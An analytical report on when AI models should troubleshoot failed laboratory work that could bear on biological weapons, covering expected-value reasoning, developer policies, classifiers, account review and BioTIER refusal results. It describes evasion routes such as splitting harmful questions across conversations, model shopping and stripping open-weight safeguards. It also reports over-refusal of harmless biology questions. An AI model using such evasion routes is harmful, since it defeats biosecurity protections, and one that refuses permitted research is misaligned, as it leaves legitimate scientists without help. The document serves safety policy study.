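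An attempt already under way mainly affects U. A person who describes what happened yesterday has a workplace, materials and the will to continue, all of which a person asking what might go wrong in general may lack. Wintermute and colleagues expect any harmful use of AI agents in biology, like beneficial uses, to take many exchanges, alternating with laboratory results. A report of a failed experiment therefore reveals little about the person's intentions.

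The user's stage matters for a similar reason. Take a project with five steps, each of which the user has a 20% chance of completing alone and a 60% chance with the model. The uplift from one reply depends on when it comes:

| Help with one step | Rise in the chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Last step, with the other four done | 40 percentage points |
| First step, if the model will help with the rest | 5 percentage points |
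| First step, if the model will decline the rest | 0.06 percentage points |

Early help is of little use to someone who will get none later. This is a reason to answer beginners' questions freely and be careful near the end of a dangerous project, provided the model can tell when the project has reached that stage. But a legitimate project is also worth more near its end. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of research tools, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. A late stage should therefore count against a request only if the request also points to a dangerous product.

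Earlier turns in the conversation can change q greatly. If a message is 100 times as likely to come from someone who means harm as from anyone else, a q of one in ten million becomes about one in 100,000, and the expected harm of the diagnosis rises from $10 to about $1,000. If the user has said that they want to kill people, and one in ten people who say so mean it, even giving the public fact has an expected harm of $100,000. This helps explain a rule that Yuan and colleagues describe, that a model should disengage from a user who has clearly stated a harmful aim, even if it would give anyone else the same general information.

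A reassuring statement deserves much less weight than a threatening one. Wybitul (2025) notes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question may be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and that people can invent whatever context they put in a chat. A vaccine researcher and someone pretending to be one can type the same sentence, so it barely changes q. A threatening statement is better evidence because people who mean harm rarely gain by announcing it, but it isn't proof, since novelists and angry teenagers write such things too.

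### Partial answers

A model can also give part of the help, such as safety advice or general principles without a diagnosis. This is worth doing if it keeps more of the benefit than of the uplift. Continuing the invented example, suppose that general principles are worth $8 to an honest user and have a U of 0.0005:

| Reply | Benefit minus expected harm, q = one in a million | Benefit minus expected harm, q = one in ten million |
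|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | −$80 | +$10 |
| General principles | +$3 | +$7.50 |
| Refusal | $0 | $0 |

The partial answer is best in the first case. In the second, it withholds help for no good reason, though a refusal would be much worse. Since nobody knows which case applies, there are good reasons to choose a reply that does tolerably well in both.

Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to give as much help as the safety rules allowed. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the second model was about as safe and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. An automated grader judged the replies, and nobody tried to use them, so the test didn't measure how much uplift remained.

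Partial answers are difficult in troubleshooting because general advice can be what a stuck person needs. Even advice that names no product, such as "change one thing at a time", may rescue a project. Reilly and colleagues corrected five wrong decisions by a model, each with a single general sentence, though people may respond less well to such hints than models do.

Adding a warning to a complete diagnosis also doesn't make the answer partial, because the user can ignore the warning and still use the diagnosis. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help when the prompt involved the most hazardous targets.

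A model can also reveal information by the way it declines. If it corrects a user's mistaken theories about a failure but refuses to discuss the correct one, the user can infer that it is right. Once a project is clearly one the model should not help with, the model should stop evaluating the user's guesses altogether.

Safety advice is the easiest help to justify. Someone who has mixed two cleaning products and now has a burning throat needs to be told at once to get into fresh air and call for help. So does someone whose dangerous project has gone wrong. The advice protects neighbours and rescuers and doesn't help them fix the project, though it might also keep a would-be attacker healthy.

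### A narrow rule instead of general suspicion

These considerations support declining to troubleshoot when a reply would help with a specific product capable of killing large numbers of people, but they don't make a request for troubleshooting suspicious in itself.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in biology by sorting questions into three groups. The smallest covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which they think models should withhold from general users. The second covers research with notable potential for misuse, which they would open to verified scientists. The third covers the rest of biology, including general questions about risky subjects, and they want models always to answer it. Some of their prompts ask for troubleshooting, but these are grouped by subject like any other prompt.

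A model that became wary whenever an experiment didn't work would be least useful to students and to scientists in poorly funded laboratories. Everyone who learns a practical skill fails often, and people without a supervisor or an experienced colleague most need a chatbot's help when they do. The model would also miss a would-be attacker who asks for a good protocol at the start.

Even if a rule against troubleshooting covers only catastrophic harm, a model can still refuse to help with lesser crimes when the purpose is obvious. If someone asks why their program fails to lock a stranger's files, the model can decline because of that purpose, without deciding whether debugging help goes beyond public information.

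### When the fault is the same in harmless and harmful work

Requests about generic faults are the hardest for a narrow rule to handle. One example is contamination, in which unwanted microbes get into a culture (a population of cells or microbes grown on purpose). Contamination is common, and both the problem and most of the advice are much the same in a school project, a cancer laboratory and a weapons programme. Yet it can stall a project for weeks, so the answer to the stalling question is yes.

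The expected-value rule still favours answering. So many students and researchers have this problem that the share who mean harm, q, must be tiny. If q is one in 100 million and the advice has a U of 0.01, the expected harm is $1, well below the $20 benefit. If the user adds that the culture is of a dangerous organism and explains what they want to do with it, q may rise ten-thousandfold. The expected harm would then be $10,000, and the rule would favour declining, even though the fault and the advice are the same.

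A careful attacker will therefore leave those details out. This makes the advice worse when the diagnosis depends on them, as happened when the baker didn't mention the scalding tap. An attacker who conceals the product may get advice that doesn't suit it. But when the fault is generic, the product hardly matters and concealing it barely affects the advice, so a model that declines only when the user names a dangerous product will mostly catch careless attackers.

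The model could ask what the user is growing. An honest answer takes a few seconds and often improves the advice. A user can lie, but the lie must stay consistent with the photographs and results they share later.

Sometimes the data accompanying a request reveal a hazard that the request doesn't mention. One task by Wintermute and colleagues asks for ordinary help with producing a protein, and only an attached file shows that the protein is dangerous. Many of the systems they tested missed hazards hidden this way, and seemed to refuse based more on the wording of the request than on the biology. A model that examines the file has a chance of noticing the hazard, but there is no file to examine when someone types only that their cultures keep going bad.

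Wybitul would resolve such cases by checking the person instead of the question. Users would prove their identity or show a safety certificate before getting answers in a sensitive category. Wybitul estimates from the topics of a million Claude conversations that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would add a step to only 0.85% of queries. That average is a little misleading because the extra steps would fall mostly on the few people whose daily work involves such questions. As Wybitul acknowledges, verification also links people's names to their questions and may exclude researchers in countries without the right certificates. It also wouldn't stop an insider with genuine credentials.

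Verifying users makes sense for advice that few people need, but not for common questions such as why a culture has gone cloudy. A model should answer those questions, even though it will occasionally help someone it shouldn't. Other barriers then have to stop that person. Wintermute and colleagues mention checks on synthetic DNA orders, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon.

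### Objections to declining

Nearly everyone who asks for help with a failed experiment has a good reason, so a refusal mostly denies help to people who pose no danger. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to research a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. The model refused on biosecurity grounds, although the earlier Opus 5 had answered.

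The expected-value rule already accounts for these people. Even if q is one in a million, so that 999,999 of every million askers are honest, declining can be right if the harm is large enough. But the figure for B may be too low. If the average honest asker loses $200 worth of work instead of $20, the diagnosis in the example is worth giving even at one in a million. The objection is strongest against poorly targeted refusals. Many of the systems that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused routine research requests about as often as concealed hazardous ones, or more often, so honest users were hindered without much gain in protection.

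In the five-step project, if every step is necessary, declining only the last step lowers the chance of finishing from 7.8% to 2.6%, the same as declining only the first. This suggests that a refusal at the last step is not too late, though others argue that it is. A late refusal is probably somewhat less effective in practice, because the person has already learned something and has more reason to search elsewhere. The bigger difficulty is that the model may not recognise the last step. Wybitul describes attackers who break a harmful question into a series of mundane ones, each of which a model will answer. A model that considers the whole conversation has some defence against this, but not if the attacker opens a new conversation for each question.

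The best-supported objection to declining is that another model will answer. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 398 questions that they think models should refuse. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379, and six models together answered 388. The researchers call this use of several models "model shopping". They recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was right, and they asked single questions instead of holding conversations. A permissive model that misdiagnoses failures could waste months of an attacker's time.

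That is less reassuring if permissive models are also good. In the bede.im comparison, a molecular biologist scored the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The biologist wrote and marked the only question, which asked for a summary of research, not a diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or any reason to do so, but a highly motivated attacker might manage it.

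In the formula, a rival model reduces U. If four in five harmful askers would get equally good help elsewhere, the expected harm of the diagnosis falls from $100 to $20, which equals the benefit of answering. But honest askers can switch too, as the bede.im researcher did. If four in five of them would also get equally good help just as easily, the benefit of answering falls from $20 to $4, and declining is still better. So other models favour answering only if people who mean harm switch more readily than everyone else. Determined attackers may well do so, but someone acting on impulse may give up.

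If every developer justifies answering by saying that other models would answer anyway, none of them refuses. Marshall and colleagues argue that if all leading models reliably declined a category of question, an attacker would gain nothing by switching between them. That is a good reason for developers to agree on a common rule, but a weaker reason for any one of them to refuse first, since a single capable open-weight model without safeguards can undo the agreement, and nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

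The measured uplift for novices at the bench is small. The pooled estimate from the largest trial was a 1.42-fold increase in success, and even that was uncertain. Suppose a harmful project has a one in 1,000 chance of success without a model. A 1.42-fold increase would raise that chance by 0.00042, which is U. At a q of one in a million, the expected harm from eight weeks of help would be $4.20. That much help is worth far more than $20 to an honest user, so on these figures a model should answer almost everything.

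The trial's results are a good argument against broad refusals but a weaker one for answering a specific question late in a dangerous project, because an average over thousands of ordinary messages can hide the few that would have solved someone's problem. Newer models also avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's conversations.

No trial could rule out the amount of uplift that matters here. With a q of one in a million, the verdict in the example changes at a U of 0.002. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small from the trial's unaided success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need about 245,000 people in each group. People who want fewer refusals therefore can't cite a null result as proof of safety, while the case for more refusals relies on an effect that nobody will be able to confirm directly.

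Hands-on trials are slow. If developers let a model answer freely until a trial found clear uplift, as some people propose, the model would probably have been on sale for months by then. Faster tests can come first, such as the one Gupta and colleagues ran before release, but they measure plans rather than results.

One problem with acting before there is proof is that almost any subject might turn out to be dangerous. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, offers a partial remedy. It recommends that developers specify in advance how their safeguards will get stronger as biological uplift increases, report how they reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge, and publish how often they block harmless prompts. Developers should also specify in advance which results would lead them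 to lift a refusal. They can lift a mistaken refusal within a day, but without that commitment they have little reason to look for one.

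## How developers draw and enforce the line

Developers have to turn judgements like these into written rules, then build systems that apply those rules to an enormous number of messages. The rules are clearer about instructions for causing harm than about help fixing a failed attempt.

### What the written rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could hurt people, including any steps towards CBRN weapons. If a subject has both legitimate and harmful uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". In OpenAI's examples, the model may confirm that the US government regulates a certain virus, but must refuse to explain how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a larger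 one.

This is the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. The notes list no change to the rule on hazardous information, so it probably still applies in much the same form.

The rule doesn't mention troubleshooting, and its wording fits requests for a protocol better than questions about why one failed. A diagnosis such as "the kitchen was too cold" contains no steps, quantities or calculations. It might count as a strategic insight, but that takes some interpretation.

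OpenAI is more explicit about error correction. Its models may translate, summarise or fix the grammar of harmful text that a user supplies, because a user who already has the text gains little from a new version. But they must not fill in missing parts, or "clarify or correct instructions" that serve a harmful purpose. For example, a model could translate a recipe for something dangerous that mistakenly lists 24 ml of an ingredient instead of 240 ml, but it couldn't correct the amount.

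The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has the clearest rule on troubleshooting. OpenAI restricts help that could make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment", improving a method for growing a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. It expects that an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", so it is more concerned about sustained help than about a single bad reply.

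OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, imperfect safeguards are more useful than they look, provided their failures are fairly independent. Suppose a project needs five pieces of hazardous advice, and the safeguards let each one through 30% of the time. All five would then get through only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But if three of the five concern a subject the safeguards always miss, all five would get through 9% of the time.

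In the May 2026 version preserved in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, the weapons clause of Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to "synthesize, or otherwise develop" biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or their precursors. The clause doesn't mention troubleshooting, but repairing a failed weapon is a way of developing one. Legitimate research presents harder cases, and there Anthropic draws the line mainly by subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the dual-use subjects that the company's Fable 5 model won't handle. The model therefore won't answer a virologist's question about a failed experiment, whether the virologist wants a fact, a protocol or a diagnosis.

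Google DeepMind assesses its models against capability levels. Marshall and colleagues report that the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons, but added precautionary protections to both. A capability level can determine when protections start, but it doesn't specify which questions about a failed experiment a model should answer.

### Training the model to refuse, or to give the safe part

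The first safeguard is the model itself. During training, the developer gives it examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for responding safely. Its responses can depend on everything in the current conversation, including attached files, but normally not on the user's other conversations.

OpenAI published these scores for biology, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Type of prompt | What counts as correct | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
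|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | safe reply | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| Dual-use | safe reply | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Harmless | no needless refusal | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

OpenAI fairly calls the score's drop from 98.9 to 97.8 a slight regression, but it means needless refusals doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Harmless questions are also far more common than severe ones. At these rates, if 100 of a hypothetical million biology questions were severe, Astra would give five or six fewer dangerous replies than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuse about 11,000 more harmless questions. Both numbers are probably lower in real use, because OpenAI's test includes prompts that testers wrote to be difficult. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single dangerous reply would do, as in the expected-value rule.

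OpenAI also trained Astra to have a stricter setting, which the company can turn on in high-risk situations. The same model can therefore answer one person's dual-use question and decline another's.

Refusal training works poorly for questions about generic faults, because a question about a spoiled culture may contain no sign of danger. It can also lead a model to refuse a harmless question that names a frightening organism.

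In August 2025, OpenAI adopted safe completions, which let a model partly answer a borderline question instead of having to either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues found these partial answers more helpful than plain refusals and about as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists them as a feature of every GPT-5 model. OpenAI has since made the share of safe completions its main measure on difficult conversations. It reports that Astra is better than its predecessors both at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones. That result combines all subjects, so it is consistent with the small decline in biology.

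The safe part of an answer is often of little use to someone who is stuck. One harmless prompt in BioTIER, the refusal test by Marshall and colleagues, comes from a researcher who can't recover any DNA from a routine procedure and has already changed two things without success. An answer limited to general principles would probably repeat what this person has already tried, though a beginner with the same problem might find it very useful.

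### Classifiers that read the messages

Training can fail, so developers also run separate classifiers that can stop a reply the model would otherwise give.

Anthropic writes rules about which biology requests to allow, uses them to produce training examples, and trains a small classifier model on those examples. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. A false alarm does less harm under this system than under a plain refusal, since the user may still get a decent answer.

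But the fallback protects against misuse only to the extent that Opus 5 is worse at the task or declines it. The gap may be small for written troubleshooting, since Opus 5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test was only four points below that of Mythos 5, a model from the same class as Fable 5. The gap may well be larger for tasks such as designing molecules. Opus models also refuse many hazardous requests themselves, and Opus 4.8 declined about 95% of those in BioTIER.

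OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies which kind of threat a reply might contribute to and blocks the reply if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numerical activity inside the main model as it generates a reply. If the pattern resembles the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses the reply and checks it before the user sees any more.

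Classifiers handle troubleshooting badly when innocent work looks just like dangerous work. Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist on such a project who asked for help with a failed extraction would be asking for help obtaining a toxin. Anthropic also sets the classifier to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

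### Looking at a whole account

Some patterns show up only over days or weeks. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds, first with software and sometimes then with human reviewers. In biology and chemistry, one warning sign is repeated attempts to get actionable help that OpenAI's policy doesn't allow. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, switch it to stricter settings, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban the user.

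Account review suits troubleshooting, which usually takes many messages. If each message in a dangerous project had a 10% chance of being flagged, 20 messages would produce at least one flag about 88% of the time. But an honest virologist who sent 20 similar messages would be flagged just as often, and OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool". Inviting such people to apply for verified access makes more sense than banning them. Review can also come too late, because the user may already have read the replies that led to the flag.

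Review gets harder when many people share one account. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, about the company's September threat report, describes requests that reached Claude through a platform used by many life scientists. One case reportedly involved help with a grant proposal. Drafting a proposal is ordinary office work, and a single biology request can look legitimate even if the larger project is dangerous. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

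### Checking the person

Verified access relaxes some of these safeguards for people who can show who they are and what they do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme vets organisations and their intended uses. Approved users can get narrowly defined dual-use help, but OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous requests. OpenAI limits this kind of access to select institutions that have a service agreement with the company and adequate biosafety and security controls, according to its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

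Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser biology safeguards on several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can apply through the program for advanced capabilities.

Verification tends to favor users who already have other help with troubleshooting. Someone at an established institute is likely to have both the paperwork and an experienced colleague who could diagnose the problem. A student working alone, an amateur or a scientist at a small laboratory is less likely to have either. Verification also reveals more about the person than about the experiment. Marshall and colleagues list other difficulties, including shared credentials, uneven oversight between institutions, and the fact that confirming someone's identity doesn't confirm their intentions.

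### How 52 models did on BioTIER

BioTIER tests whether models answer prompts they should refuse and whether they refuse prompts they should answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users (249 from the catastrophe group and 149 from the group reserved for verified scientists). It should answer the other 144, which include 60 about safe aspects of risky subjects.

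Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each model ten times. Three language models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, unless the developer's own filter had already blocked it. A reply that contained the requested content counted as an answer, even with warnings, and one that offered only generic information counted as a refusal. A good safe completion would therefore count as a correct refusal on a dangerous prompt and as over-refusal on a harmless one.

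The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 themes, none of which is troubleshooting. The closest theme covers past weapons programmes, and its description includes records of problems and their solutions. Troubleshooting is only one way of wording a prompt, so the overall scores can't show whether models treat a question about a failed experiment differently from a request for instructions.

In one of the published examples, a researcher describes disappointing results from an experiment with a virus and asks what went wrong. The experts reserved the answer for verified scientists, but they want every model to answer the request about missing DNA. The requests differ only in subject; in both, the user reports a failure in detail and asks for a diagnosis.

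On the prompts that models should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. Rates varied a good deal among models from most developers, including Anthropic, whose Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. Nearly every model overlooked one theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't identify for safety reasons. For each of the four most cautious models, this theme accounted for more than 40% of the prompts it wrongly answered. This clustering weakens the hope that an attacker who gets past the safeguards once will probably fail the next time.

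Over-refusal was less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Marshall and colleagues found that these refusals clustered among prompts about safe aspects of risky subjects. Sonnet refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts, so if nearly all of those refusals were in that category, it refused more than half of the category's 60 prompts. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse both conceptual and practical questions.

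The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and the same marking:

| Model | Refused correctly, May | Refused correctly, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Three of the four models behaved very differently within weeks, though their names hadn't changed, so a refusal score can go out of date within a couple of months. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but in July nearly all came from a filter around it, which Google seems to have added or switched on. On harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two percentage points of their earlier scores. This test therefore suggests that models can become more cautious without becoming much less useful to honest users.

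SecureBio later ran BioTIER on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards. In the results OpenAI published, Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. That is roughly 66 more correct refusals and five more mistaken ones.

### What the safeguards cost researchers

In the largest published case of over-refusal in 2026, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It did this because it thought the model could significantly help someone make a weapon and its classifiers couldn't yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's new safeguards, which also covered other subjects, were "still stricter than would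 be ideal".

The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. People should now have far less trouble asking about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, which suggests the first version caught such questions. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the remaining fallbacks are triggered by harmless questions, or what share of all biology questions still trigger one.

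The improvement did little for working biologists. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A later Anthropic announcement, *Expanding support for scientists*, offers researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those in biology and chemistry can use only the company's Opus models for their research. Anthropic is also setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its most capable class of models, and has enrolled the first participants.

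OpenAI has published less about the scale of the problem, but it acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". It addresses this mainly through the access programmes.

These figures count blocked questions but don't measure how long each refusal delays the user, which can be anything from a minute to a month. A user can look up a term that a model refuses to define, but if the model refuses to diagnose a failed experiment, the user may find nothing written about it and have to repeat the work, wait for a colleague or give up. Because this kind of help is harder to find elsewhere, troubleshooting can give more uplift than stating a fact, and wrongly refusing it is likely to set users back more.

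### What the refusal tests miss

Marshall and colleagues plan to extend BioTIER to longer conversations, other languages and images, and to measure whether the answers are accurate and usable. For now, a model can score very well on BioTIER and still help someone through a hazardous project if each message looks ordinary.

Developers know about this problem. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals harmful intent, but those tests cover self-harm and violence. The biology scores in the table above measure only the model's replies, without the monitor that works alongside it.

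Counting refusals would be a poor way to score a long conversation, because a single answer can matter more than all the others. A model might refuse nine requests out of ten and still give the one diagnosis the user needed. Testers would learn more by measuring how much of a task people complete. They could choose a harmless laboratory project, set the safeguards to treat it as forbidden, and ask novices to complete it with the protected model, an unprotected model or the internet alone. A second group, working on a similar project that the safeguards allow, would show how often the safeguards interfere with permitted work.
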